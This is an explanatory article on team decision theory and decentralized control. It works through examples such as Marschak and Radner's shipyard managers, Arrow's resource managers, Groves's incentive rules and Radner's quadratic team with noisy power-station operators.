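# Team decision theory and decentralized control: how decision-makers with different information and one goal led to models of limited memory

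## One goal, different information: the basic ideas

Team decision theory is the mathematical study of groups whose members want the same outcome but know different things when they act. Economists began it in the 1950s as a theory of organizations. Control engineers, who call their branch of it decentralized control, apply it to systems with several controllers in different places. In a large power grid, for example, the controller at each generator has only local measurements, yet its adjustments can affect the whole grid. Members of such a group have nothing to bargain over, but each has to act without some of what the others know, so they need to agree beforehand on who will do what in which circumstances. The same mathematics applies to a single person with a bad memory, who is in much the same position.

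A team, in the technical sense, is a set of decision-makers with one common objective and common beliefs, who make different decisions and may have different information. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, require team members to agree on the probabilities of uncertain events as well as on which outcomes are better. Two doctors who both want a patient to recover are not a team in this sense if they would still disagree about the likely diagnosis after reading all the same test results. Team members start with the same probabilities, but their estimates may diverge as each updates on different observations.

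### The general problem

Let $x$ stand for the state of the world, meaning everything relevant that no member controls, such as the weather or a customer's budget. Member $i$ knows $y_i$ when acting, and $y_i$ usually reveals only part of $x$. A decision rule $g_i$ is a function from what member $i$ knows to what member $i$ does. It fixes an action for every value that $y_i$ could take, as a standing instruction does ("accept any offer above 20"). The information structure is the specification of who knows what when acting. The payoff $U$ depends on the state and on everyone's actions together, and since nobody knows the state for certain, the team goes by the expected payoff, the probability-weighted average of $U$ over all possible states. The team problem is to choose rules $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that maximize

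$$E\big[\,U(x,\; g_1(y_1),\; \dots,\; g_n(y_n))\,\big].$$

The members choose the rules together, before any of them observes anything, and then act separately. In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1982) calls the restriction in this formula "informational feasibility", meaning that a decision cannot depend on information the decision-maker doesn't have. Member 1's rule can depend on $y_1$ but not on $y_2$. Without that restriction, a team problem would be an ordinary problem of choice under uncertainty.

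*Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, 2012) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The state takes one of three values. Member 1 chooses up or down and can tell only whether the state is 1. Member 2 chooses left or right and can tell only whether the state is 3. The table gives the team's loss for each combination. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

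| State (probability) | up, left | up, right | down, left | down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (0.3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (0.4) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best rule for member 1 is "up in state 1, otherwise down", and for member 2 "left in state 3, otherwise right". The losses in the three states are then 0, 1 and 0, so the expected loss is 0.3. Each state's loss is the lowest in its row, so two people with partial views do as well here as one person who sees everything. Under a different information structure, in which member 2 could not tell the states apart at all, the lowest attainable expected loss would be 0.9.

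Each member in this example has two distinguishable situations and two actions, which gives four possible rules each and only sixteen pairs to check. With ten situations each, there would be more than a million pairs, and with observations that vary continuously there are infinitely many. Arrow remarks that optimizing over functions is intrinsically harder than optimizing over variables. An obvious shortcut is to adjust one member's rule at a time until no change to any one member's rule improves the result. Theorists call the resulting set of rules person-by-person optimal, but it can still be worse than the team-optimal set, which no other permitted set can beat.

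### Central control and games

In a centralized problem, one decision-maker has all the information. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2014) describes the standard version as one in which a single controller remembers all its past observations and decisions. The centralized problem is a natural benchmark for a team because a central planner could always imitate the team's rules, so it can never do worse than the team.

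Arrow works out a case in which the planner does strictly better. Several managers each control the supply of one resource. A joint product needs one unit of every resource per unit of output, so output equals the smallest contribution, and anything a manager delivers beyond that is wasted. Each resource also has an alternative use with a fixed, lower value per unit. A planner who knew all the supplies would have every manager deliver an amount equal to the smallest supply and put the rest to the alternative use. But each manager knows only their own supply. Arrow proves that when the supplies are independent, the best rule is for every manager to deliver everything up to the same fixed ceiling and divert the rest.

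If two resources have supplies uniform between 0 and 1 and an alternative value of 0.25 per unit, Arrow's formula gives a ceiling of 0.5, and the team's expected payoff is about 0.354. The expected payoff would be 0.333 if the team delivered everything to the joint product, 0.25 if it abandoned the joint product, and about 0.417 if it had full information. Good rules therefore recover part of the loss from missing information, and the remaining gap of about 0.063 is the most that full communication could be worth to this team.

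Each player in a game has their own payoff and may gain by concealing what they know, whereas the members of a team share one goal. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, observes that the standard team problem contains no incentive problem because there is no conflict of interest. People in real firms often do have conflicting interests, and Groves himself studied employees whose aims differ from their employer's. Mahajan and Mannan point out that team members also don't have to divide the proceeds, which is a major concern of cooperative game theory.

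One can still describe a team as a game in which all players receive identical payoffs, but the usual solution of a game, an equilibrium, is too weak a standard for a team. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. For a team, this condition is called person-by-person optimality. People with a common goal who can plan together have no reason to settle for it if changing several strategies together would do better.

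### A forgetful person as a team

Most theories of individual decision assume no forgetting, meaning that a decision-maker still knows at each decision everything she knew or did earlier. Game theorists call this assumption perfect recall. With it, one can use backward induction, or dynamic programming, which finds the best last action for each possible history and then steps back to the decision before. This works because the last decision-maker knows the whole history, so one can find her best action without first settling the earlier rules. If she lacks part of the history, she has to infer it from what she sees. Her inference depends on the rule that the earlier decision-maker followed, and the best earlier rule depends on hers, so the two rules have to be found together.

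In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968), the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen named the classical information structure, in which everyone who acts at a given time has the same data, and any data available at one time remain available at every later time. Under his definition, a structure is nonclassical if a later decision-maker lacks something that an earlier one knew, or if people act at the same moment on different data. Usage varies. Mahajan and colleagues keep a separate category for partially nested structures, in which anyone whose observations depend on another's action also knows what that other knew. Many of these are nonclassical under Witsenhausen's definition.

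Witsenhausen listed the physical situations that lead to nonclassical structures, and limited memory in a controller stands there next to control from several widely separated stations. A small example shows why the two belong together:

- On Monday Ana reads the weather forecast and decides whether to rent a tent for a party. On Tuesday, having forgotten the forecast and her decision, she reads the guests' replies and decides how many chairs to order.
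- On Monday Ana reads the forecast and decides about the tent. On Tuesday her colleague Ben, who cannot reach her, reads the replies and decides about the chairs.

In both versions, the tent decision can depend only on the forecast and the chair decision only on the replies. If $g_1$ is the tent rule and $g_2$ is the chair rule, both versions are the problem of maximizing $E[U(x, g_1(\text{forecast}), g_2(\text{replies}))]$. Forgetful Ana can choose from the same pairs of rules as Ana and Ben, and each pair has the same expected payoff in both versions, so the best pair is the same. If Ana remembered the forecast and her tent decision, she would have more rules to choose from, because her chair rule could also depend on them.

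This equivalence depends on three conditions. First, Ana must remember her plan even though she forgets the facts, so that on Tuesday she still follows the chair rule she chose before Monday. Second, she must know that it is Tuesday. If she could not tell the two occasions apart, she would need one rule for both, a restriction that Ana and Ben do not face. Third, her wishes must stay the same overnight, or the two days' decisions would no longer serve one objective.

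Theorists have used the equivalence in both directions. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, treat a person who decides on several occasions, with different information each time, as a separate team member on each occasion. Mahajan and colleagues follow the same convention, so three control stations acting over ten periods count as a team of thirty. Detwarasiti and Shachter do the reverse, representing a whole team as one rational individual with imperfect recall. They prefer this because the analysis then does not depend on who makes which decision, and because it makes it easy to compare the value of different ways of sharing information. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, designed limited memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) for "multiple or forgetful decision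 makers".

### Static and dynamic teams

Ana could leave herself a note, which in the two-person version is a message to Ben. In both versions, the note changes what the Tuesday decision-maker observes, so the team is dynamic. A team is dynamic if at least one member's action affects what another member observes, and static otherwise.

Ho and Chu stress that the members of a static team may observe and act at quite different times, as long as no action influences another member's information. The party problem is static if guests reply without knowing about the tent. It becomes dynamic if they hear of the tent and more of them accept, because the number of acceptances on Tuesday then depends partly on what Ana did on Monday.

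Ho and Chu explained why dynamic teams are harder than static ones. The probabilities of what each member will observe are fixed from the start in a static team, but in a dynamic team they depend on the earlier members' rules, which are part of the solution being sought. A member may also choose an action partly for its direct effect and partly for the information it gives a later decision-maker, which theorists call signalling. Witsenhausen therefore recommended treating communication links, with their delays, noise and running costs, as part of the system under control, and the policy for using them as part of the control policy.

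He later proved that a suitable change of probability measure converts any dynamic team problem into a static one. But according to Mahajan and colleagues, very little is known about solving static problems unless the random quantities are Gaussian, the observations linear and the losses quadratic.

All of this assumes that members decide in a fixed order. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) distinguishes such sequential teams from non-sequential ones, where the order depends on chance or on what other members do. A non-sequential problem must be stated with extra care, because two members might each have to wait for the other.

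### Dates

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as a first step because it was a particularly simple form of organization. According to Arrow, the purpose was to bring the cost of information into the economics of allocation, where most writers had treated it as negligible. Radner and Marschak circulated *Team Decision Problems* as a discussion paper in 1955, and it appeared as a journal article by Radner in 1962. Witsenhausen's counterexample followed in 1968, and Marschak and Radner's book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, in 1972. Around 2000, computer scientists formulated the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a model of a team that acts repeatedly on a hidden, changing state, with each member relying on separate observations. Lauritzen and Nilsson published their article on LIMIDs in 2001. Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin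 (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, judge that conceptual and technical difficulties slowed the theory's development and that much of the progress came in the last two decades.

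## The shipyard: two managers who each know one price

A shipyard story in Marschak and Radner's 1972 book became a standard example of a team, and Detwarasiti and Shachter retell it in adapted form. A firm sells ships in two markets, West and East, with a manager in each. It has a new dock and an old, less efficient one. Each manager negotiates privately with a customer who offers a price for one ship, and must accept or refuse without knowing the price offered to the other. If only one manager accepts, the yard builds the ship in the new dock, but if both accept, it must build the second ship in the old dock at a higher cost. Whether a price is worth accepting therefore depends on what the other manager does.

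The numbers are illustrative. Each price is either 36 or 26, with equal probability. The two prices are independent, so knowing one doesn't help a manager predict the other. The first ship costs 20 to build and the second costs 30. The table gives the yard's profit in each case. If both managers refuse, the profit is zero.

| West price, East price | Only West accepts | Only East accepts | Both accept |
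|---|---|---|---|
| 36, 36 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| 36, 26 | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| 26, 36 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 26, 26 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

### What observing and communicating are worth

How well the yard can do depends on what the managers know when they decide:

| What the managers know | Best rules | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither price | Both accept | 12 |
| Each knows their own price | One accepts any price, the other accepts only 36 | 14 |
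| Both know both prices | Accept both orders if both prices are 36, otherwise only the better one | 15 |

If the managers had to decide before hearing any offer, each could expect an average price of 31. One ship would earn an average profit of 31 − 20 = 11, and a second would add 31 − 30 = 1, so both managers should accept.

Now each manager hears only their own price before deciding. If West accepts every order, West's ship earns 11 on average. East's ship is then always the second one and costs 30, so East should accept 36 and refuse 26. That adds 6 half the time, or 3 on average, for a total of 14. With full sharing, the managers can pick the best entry in every row of the profit table, which gives 22, 16, 16 and 6, an average of 15. The private rules earn less than full sharing only when West hears 26 and East hears 36. Both then accept, and the yard makes 12 instead of the 16 it would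 have made from East's order alone.

Observing prices is therefore worth 2 to this team, and communicating them is worth another 1. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) define the value of communication as the best expected payoff with it minus the best without it. A telephone line between the two managers would be worth installing only if it cost less than 1 per pair of offers.

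One cannot always split such a value among the separate pieces of information. Under the best private rules, West accepts any price, so West's observation contributes nothing and East's accounts for the whole gain of 2. A message from East to West would also be worth nothing if West did not know the West price. But West's observation and East's message are worth 1 together, because a West manager who has heard 26 can decline it after learning that East has heard 36. That one-way message already raises the profit to 15, so a reply from West would add nothing.

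People who design information systems by judgement often get this wrong. For *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, researchers asked sixty business and government executives to recommend an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few did any mathematics, and ten percent recommended the optimal system. Some of the rest collected too little information, or relied on information at a place it never reached. Others collected too much information, which didn't repay its cost, went unused, or lowered expected gross profit when used because the decisions depended on one another.

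### Checking one manager at a time

A set of rules that no change to a single member's rule can improve is person-by-person optimal, or "person-by-person satisfactory" in Marschak and Radner's own term. If $g_i^*$ is member $i$'s rule and $g_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's, the condition is

$$E\big[U(x, g_i^*, g_{-i}^*)\big] \;\ge\; E\big[U(x, g_i, g_{-i}^*)\big]$$

for every member $i$ and every rule $g_i$ that member $i$'s information permits. A team-optimal set always meets this condition, because otherwise a change to one rule would improve it. Arrow relied on this to find the ceiling rule for managers who each know one supply: he asked what one manager should do when the others' rules are fixed, and so narrowed the search to rules of one simple form.

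In the shipyard, neither manager can improve on the best private rules by changing only their own rule. If the other manager accepts with probability $q$, accepting an order adds 20 to the yard's costs with probability $1-q$ and 30 with probability $q$. The expected extra cost is $20 + 10q$, and a manager should accept any price above it. Under the best private rules, West always accepts, so $q = 1$ for East, the expected extra cost is 30, and East is right to accept only 36. East accepts half the time, so $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for West, the expected extra cost is 25, and West is right to accept both prices.

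The pairs in which both managers follow the same rule fail this test. If both accept everything, the profit is only 12, and either would do better to start refusing 26. If both hold out for 36, the profit is 13.5, but the yard gets no order a quarter of the time, so either would do better to start accepting 26. The best arrangement therefore gives the managers different rules even though they are identically placed, since two managers who had to follow the same fixed rule could earn at most 13.5. The yard earns the same whichever manager takes which role, but they have to settle the roles before the offers arrive.

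Each manager has four possible rules, so checking all sixteen pairs confirms that 14 is the maximum. Another proof uses "shadow prices on information", an idea that Evstigneev and colleagues develop for a large class of team problems. Suppose both managers know both prices, but a manager who accepts 26 receives an extra 4 if the other price is 36 and pays 4 if the other price is 26. These transfers average zero for a manager who knows only their own price, so they don't change the expected profit of any permitted rule. Fully informed managers could choose the best action in each case, and with the transfers they would get 22, 16, 16 and 2, which average 14. Managers who know only their own price therefore can't beat 14, and the transfers exactly offset the advantage of knowing the other price.

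Evstigneev and colleagues prove that such prices exist when the objective is concave (roughly, extra amounts bring diminishing returns), the sets of possible decisions are convex, and some further conditions hold. A set containing only "accept" and "refuse" is not convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee prices for the shipyard, although they do exist in this example.

### Rules that nobody can improve alone

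In this shipyard, the only person-by-person optimal pairs are the best pair and its mirror image, so the test is enough to find the maximum. In other problems, a pair can pass the test without being the best. Suppose the two managers must also order steel from supplier A or supplier B, without conferring, and the yard can use steel from only one of them. The team gets 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing B is person-by-person optimal because a manager who switched alone would reduce the payoff from 6 to 0, even though switching together would raise it to 10. A manager who is unsure of the other's choice should choose A only if the probability that the other chooses A is above 3/8.

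If the managers improve one rule at a time, where they stop may depend on who moves first. If the first manager starts with A and the second with B, they end at 6 when the first manager begins the adjusting and at 10 when the second does.

Detwarasiti and Shachter found the same thing in their own version of the shipyard, which they draw as an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, uncertainties and payoffs. They add a dock supervisor who first decides whether to move some infrastructure from the new dock to the old one. Moving it makes the old dock cheaper to use and the new dock more expensive, and both managers see the supervisor's decision. The prices are also correlated. West's price is high with probability 0.25. East's is high with probability 0.9 if West's is high, and 0.1 if West's is low.

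The best of the 512 combinations of rules gives an expected profit of 11.3. The supervisor leaves the infrastructure where it is, East accepts only a high price, and West accepts only a *low* one. The managers exchange no messages, but when West is offered a high price, East has probably been offered one too. East's order is then worth 19 by itself, whereas taking both orders would bring the total down to 15, so West does better to refuse and leave the new dock free.

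Detwarasiti and Shachter then improved one decision at a time, starting from random choices and trying all six orders in which the three people could take their turns. Four of the six orders stopped at a profit of 10.8. In that solution, the supervisor moves the infrastructure, West accepts everything and East accepts only a high price. If only the supervisor changes, leaving the infrastructure in place, the profit falls to 10.7 because West still accepts everything. If only West changes, adopting a better rule for when the infrastructure stays in place, the profit remains 10.8 because the supervisor still moves it. Making both changes together raises the profit to 11.3.

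They remedied this by choosing each manager's rule as though the supervisor were equally likely to do either thing, so that a manager has a sensible rule even for the case that the current plan never reaches. The method then reached 11.3 from all six orders, but its guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. In this example, it rules out any gain from a joint change by the supervisor and one manager, but not from a change by all three.

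### Why Marschak built the theory

Marschak's interest in who knows what in an economy went back to his first published paper, in 1923. Arrow (1991) recounts in the memoir *Jacob Marschak* that he was joining the debate Ludwig von Mises had begun over whether a socialist economy could plan rationally. Marschak argued that socialism could use markets, and that they would probably work better there than under capitalist monopolies. Around 1950 he was working on liquidity, or how easily an asset can be turned into cash, and saw how much economic behaviour depends on people expecting to learn something new. He began to value information by the extra benefit one could get from its best use. His questions about what communication is worth and what limits it led him to study teams. He presented the idea in French at a Paris colloquium in 1952 and published it in English two years later.

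Economists already had a theory of decentralized allocation, but it treated information oddly. Arrow observed in the paper on resource managers that the case for decentralizing rests on the cost of moving information. If moving it cost nothing, one office could collect every fact and compute the best allocation. Yet the literature looked for procedures that reached the fully optimal allocation with as few messages as possible. When messages have a real cost, the best allocation usually falls short of the full-information ideal, as the shipyard's 14 falls short of 15.

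Marschak's approach was to fix the channels and the amount of communication, find the best rules under that restriction, and then compare different restrictions. Radner (2018) accordingly describes two tasks for the theory: allocating decisions and information among the members, and finding efficient rules for a given allocation. Such comparisons can favour very little communication. Groves and Radner studied a firm in which a resource manager divides a scarce input among many enterprises, each of which knows its own technology. The manager announces a price that reflects the total supply, each enterprise replies with the amount it would buy at that price, and everyone decides after this one exchange.

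If output follows a quadratic formula, the exchange does as well as one in which the enterprises tell the resource manager everything they know. An enterprise still doesn't know what the others need, so it can't be sure how much of the input it will get. But the average need of many enterprises is easy to predict, and the total loss from this ignorance stays below a fixed limit however many there are. The value of communication keeps growing with the number of enterprises, so the loss as a percentage of that value shrinks towards zero.

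The theory was harder to apply to an actual firm. C. B. McGuire's *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization* (1961) grew out of an attempt to apply it to the sales force of a wholesale bakery, a business chosen because it was simple and easy to quantify. Even so, the models left out much of how the bakery worked.

### Employees with interests of their own

Groves and Radner imagined their managers as computers that an engineer could program to serve the whole system. Real managers have careers and salaries, and may pursue their own aims, particularly when their superiors know too little to monitor them. Groves responded to this objection to team theory a year later by asking what pay rules would lead such people to act as a team.

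Under the familiar arrangement, a firm pays managers a wage for doing their jobs correctly and dismisses them otherwise. To do this in the shipyard, the head of the firm would have to know what each manager decided and what each should have decided. That is unrealistic, because the managers themselves have much of that knowledge.

Charging both managers the same amount for the dock doesn't work well either. Suppose each keeps the price of their ship minus a fixed charge. If the charge is below 26, both accept everything and the yard makes 12. If it is between 26 and 36, both hold out for 36 and the yard makes 13.5. To make 14, the yard would have to charge West less than 26 and East more. Groves and Radner had found the same difficulty in their model, where no single price for all the enterprises makes the best decisions the most profitable.

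Profit sharing avoids the problem. Each manager receives a fixed salary plus a fraction of the whole firm's profit, so whatever raises the firm's expected profit raises the manager's expected pay. This works for any team, and the head needs to know only the total profit. But everyone's pay falls when one person decides badly. Any positive fraction is enough in the model, though Groves concedes that a larger share would probably motivate people more.

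He also found a more discriminating rule for firms whose units affect each other only through the head's decisions, and whose managers have independent private information. Suppose the shipyard's head collects price reports, chooses which orders to accept and pays the building costs, while each manager is credited with the revenue from their own order. West has an offer of 26 and East has one of 36. If West reports honestly, the head accepts only East's order and West is credited with nothing. West does better by falsely reporting 36, because the head then accepts both orders and West is credited with 26.

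Groves's rule takes each manager's own revenue, adds what the head expects the rest of the firm to earn based on the reports, and subtracts a constant. Before the constant is subtracted, an honest West gets 16, which is 0 plus East's 36 minus the building cost of 20. A lying West gets 12, which is 26 plus East's 36 minus the building costs of 50. The lie costs West 4, the same amount it costs the yard. Groves proved that under this rule each manager does best by sending accurate reports and making the right decisions if the others do, and the head doesn't need to know whether any report is true.

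The condition "if the others do" matters because Groves requires only that a good pay rule make the team-optimal rules an equilibrium. Profit sharing meets this standard in the steel example, since a manager who expects the other to choose A will also choose A. But if each expects the other to choose B, both will choose B, and the team will stay at 6 under the same pay rule. Even when pay gives employees the firm's objective, they still have to agree on which set of rules to follow.

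## Radner's quadratic team: when improving one member at a time is enough

In the steel example, two managers who each expect the other to choose supplier B stay at a payoff of 6 because neither gains by switching alone. Radner proved in 1962 that this can't happen in a static team whose loss is convex and smooth. In such a team, every person-by-person optimal set of rules is also team-optimal. If the loss is also quadratic and the random quantities are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the best rules are linear, so each member multiplies their observation by a fixed number.

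### The theorem and why it holds

Write $u_i$ for member $i$'s action and $c(x, u_1, \dots, u_n)$ for the cost. The cost is convex in the actions if averaging two combinations of actions never costs more than the average of their two costs. It is smooth if it has no kinks. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state the theorem for a static team under four conditions:

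- The cost is convex and differentiable in the actions.
- The expected cost cannot fall without limit.
- The expected cost stays finite, roughly speaking, when the rules change slightly.
- The rules $g_1^*, \dots, g_n^*$ are stationary.

Rules are stationary if, for every member $i$ and almost every observation $y_i$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_i}\, E\big[c(x, u_i, g_{-i}^*)\,\big|\,y_i\big] = 0 \quad \text{at } u_i = g_i^*(y_i).$$

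In words, a slight change in member $i$'s action has no first-order effect on the expected cost, given what $i$ knows and the rules the others follow. When the cost is convex and smooth and actions can be any real number, this means that no member can lower the expected cost by changing only their own rule. Sanjari and Yüksel note that the third condition fails in some applications, and that Krainak and colleagues later found weaker conditions. If the cost is strictly convex, the best set of rules is unique.

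To see why the theorem holds, compare the stationary rules $g^*$ with any other permitted rules $g$. Let each member take the action $(1-\alpha)g_i^*(y_i) + \alpha g_i(y_i)$, which is a permitted rule because it uses only $y_i$. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the team moves gradually from $g^*$ to $g$, and its expected cost $J(\alpha)$ follows a convex curve. The slope of the curve at the start is

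$$J'(0) = \sum_i E\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_i}(x, g^*)\,\big(g_i(y_i) - g_i^*(y_i)\big)\right].$$

Each term is the effect of one member changing alone, which is zero because $g^*$ is stationary. A convex curve that starts level never falls, so $g$ is no better than $g^*$.

The steel example has no such curve. Suppose each manager independently chooses supplier A with probability $t$. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoff, $10t^2 + 6(1-t)^2$, falls from 6 to 3.75 at $t = 3/8$, then climbs to 10. With a convex cost, a team can always move gradually to a better strategy without doing worse along the way than it did at the start.

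Improving one member at a time can also fail when the cost is convex but not smooth. In Arrow's example of the resource managers, output equals the smallest contribution, so the cost is convex with a kink where the contributions are equal. If nobody contributes to the joint product, a manager who starts contributing alone only wastes the resource. Abandoning the joint product is therefore person-by-person optimal, although Arrow's ceiling rule earns more. In *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959), Radner had shown by an example how to find the best rules when the payoff is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. A linear program adjusts all the rules at once, so it can find improvements that no member could make alone.

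*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for games. If all players share one convex, continuously differentiable cost function, and the action sets are convex and compact, every equilibrium is team-optimal. The players' cost functions may differ, provided that whenever one player alone changes action, that player's cost and the team's cost change by the same amount.

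### Two power stations with noisy meters

Suppose two power stations have to correct an imbalance $x$ in a grid. Operator $i$ reads a meter that shows $y_i = x + n_i$, where $n_i$ is noise, and changes the station's output by $u_i$. The quantities $x$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The operators want to minimize

$$E\big[(u_1 + u_2 - x)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\big].$$

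The first term penalizes any remaining imbalance, and the other two penalize large adjustments. The team is static because neither adjustment affects the other operator's reading. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (Gattami, 2012) solves a team problem with these numbers, but its problem does not involve power stations.

Fix operator 2's rule and ask what operator 1 should do after reading $y_1$. Setting the derivative of the expected cost with respect to $u_1$ to zero gives

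$$2u_1 = E[x \mid y_1] - E[u_2 \mid y_1].$$

Operator 1 therefore needs to predict both the imbalance and the colleague's action. The imbalance and the noise have equal variance, so on average half of any reading is noise and $E[x \mid y_1] = y_1/2$. The colleague's noise is independent of $y_1$, so operator 1 also expects the colleague's reading to be $y_1/2$. If the rules are $u_1 = k_1 y_1$ and $u_2 = k_2 y_2$, the condition becomes $4k_1 = 1 - k_2$, and by symmetry $4k_2 = 1 - k_1$. Solving these gives $k_1 = k_2 = 1/5$, so each operator should correct a fifth of their reading.

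When both operators use the same multiple $k$, the expected cost is $(2k-1)^2 + 6k^2$, which equals 0.6 at $k = 1/5$. The table compares this cost with the costs under other rules and other information.

| What the operators know and do | Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No readings | $u_i = 0$ | 1 |
| Own reading, ignoring the colleague | $u_i = y_i/4$ | 0.625 |
| Own reading, assuming the colleague has the same estimate | $u_i = y_i/6$ | 0.611 |
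| Own reading, team-optimal | $u_i = y_i/5$ | 0.600 |
| Both readings | $u_i = (y_1+y_2)/9$ | 0.556 |
| The imbalance itself | $u_i = x/3$ | 0.333 |

The meters are worth 0.4 to this team, and a communication line between the operators would be worth only about 0.044 more. Most of the remaining cost comes from meter noise and from the adjustments themselves, which communication does not remove.

Gattami uses this example to show that separation fails in team problems. Engineers use "separation" to mean first estimating the unknown quantity, then acting as if the estimate were exact. With full information, each operator should correct a third of the imbalance. Each operator's best estimate of the imbalance is $y_i/2$, so separation gives the sensible-looking rule $y_i/6$.

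Suppose operator 1 reads 10. The best estimate of the imbalance is then 5. The reading is probably high partly because of noise in operator 1's own meter, which the colleague's meter does not share, so operator 1 should expect the colleague to read 5 and estimate an imbalance of only 2.5. Under the team-optimal rule, operator 1 contributes 2 and expects 1 from the colleague. If operator 1 instead assumed that the colleague had the same estimate, operator 1 would expect each of them to contribute about 1.67. Each operator has to predict both the state of the grid and the other's action, which depends on an estimate the first operator can't see.

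Improving one rule at a time finds the optimum here. If both operators start by doing nothing, operator 1's best reply is $k_1 = 0.25$. Operator 2 then chooses $k_2 = 0.1875$, and operator 1 revises to $k_1 \approx 0.203$. The expected cost falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.609 and 0.6006. Each reply is a quarter as far from $1/5$ as the multiple it responds to, so the process converges from any starting pair of multiples. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, say only that such updating may converge to the optimum in convex teams.

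### Larger teams

If two operators each assume that the other has the same estimate, the expected cost rises by only 0.011, but the increase is greater for larger teams. If $n$ operators share the task, with independent meters and the same kind of cost, the best rule is $u_i = y_i/(n+3)$ and the expected cost is $3/(n+3)$. Operators who assume that everyone shares their estimate use $u_i = y_i/(2n+2)$ instead.

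| Operators | Team-optimal | Assuming the same estimate | All readings shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.360 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.262 | 0.020 |

A hundred operators who make this assumption correct only about half of the imbalance between them. Each scales down their own reading to allow for noise and expects the others to correct the rest of the estimated imbalance. But the noise largely cancels out across a hundred meters, so the group could correct nearly all of the imbalance. Ignoring colleagues also becomes far worse as the team grows. Ten operators who each use $y_i/4$ overcorrect so much that their expected cost is about 4.1, compared with 1 for doing nothing.

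Identically placed operators all use the same multiple. If two such members swap their rules, the expected cost stays the same, and if the cost is convex, averaging the two arrangements gives both members the same rule without raising the expected cost. This argument doesn't apply to the two shipyard managers, who had to take different roles, because they could not average "accept" and "refuse". Sanjari and Yüksel prove that identical rules are optimal in a class of symmetric convex teams, including some with infinitely many members.

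They also warn that person-by-person optimality is a weak test in an infinite team. When the cost is an average over all the members, changing any finite number of rules leaves it unchanged, so a set of rules can pass the test however bad it is. To avoid this problem, they find the best rules for finite teams and prove, under further conditions, that these converge to the best rules for the infinite team.

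### Why curved rules do no better

The calculation for the power stations considered only multiples of the readings, but a curved rule, such as one that ignores small readings, can't do better. For jointly Gaussian quantities, the expected value of one given another is linear. So if operator 2 uses a multiple of $y_2$, operator 1's best reply among all possible rules is a multiple of $y_1$. The pair $y_i/5$ is therefore person-by-person optimal among all rules, and by Radner's theorem it is also team-optimal.

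Gattami gives a more direct proof. Under the best linear rules, the quantity that operator 1 would like to bring to zero is

$$2u_1 + u_2 - x = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(2n_1 + n_2 - 2x).$$

This remainder is uncorrelated with $y_1$. Jointly Gaussian quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent, so no function of $y_1$, linear or nonlinear, helps to predict the remainder.

The same quantity gives shadow prices on information, like those in the shipyard. Suppose both operators see everything, but operator 1 receives a rebate of $\tfrac{2}{5}(2n_1 + n_2 - 2x)$ per unit of adjustment, and operator 2 receives the corresponding amount. Each rebate averages zero given the operator's own reading, so it doesn't change the expected cost of any permitted rule. With the rebates, even fully informed operators would choose exactly $y_1/5$ and $y_2/5$, so no permitted rules can cost less than 0.6.

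Evstigneev and colleagues build their general theory on this kind of argument. They write the limit on each member's information as an equation, $u_i = E[u_i \mid y_i]$, which says that member $i$'s action must equal its own average given what member $i$ knows. The equation is linear in the rules, so finding the best rules for a static team with a convex cost and convex action sets is a convex optimization problem with linear constraints. Efficient algorithms exist for such problems when the number of possible states is finite.

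The Gaussian case is even easier to solve. When each member has one reading and chooses one number, the best multiples of the readings solve a system of linear equations with one equation per member. A team of a hundred needs only a hundred equations, even though each member has infinitely many possible readings.

If the random quantities are not Gaussian, the first part of Radner's theorem still applies, but the best rules are generally nonlinear. Suppose the imbalance is either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, while the cost and the noise stay the same. The best estimate of $x$ is then $\tanh(y_i)$, which flattens out as readings become large, and the best rule is a fixed multiple of this estimate. Strict limits on actions can also make the best rule nonlinear. Gattami gives the example of one decision-maker who sees $x$ and wants the smallest adjustment that always brings the error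 within a fixed tolerance. The best rule is to do nothing while $x$ is within the tolerance, and otherwise to correct only the excess. If the limits apply to *expected* squares instead, such as a station's average squared adjustment, linear rules remain optimal in the Gaussian case.

### Teams outside the theorem

The shipyard managers can only accept or refuse, so they can't change gradually from one deterministic rule to another. If they randomize, they can change their probabilities gradually, but as the steel example showed, they may still have to pass through worse results. Yüksel and Saldi prove that independent randomization can't improve on the best deterministic rules, and that the probability distributions a team can produce generally don't form a convex set.

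Finding the best rules can then be very hard. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general static problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for every case would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

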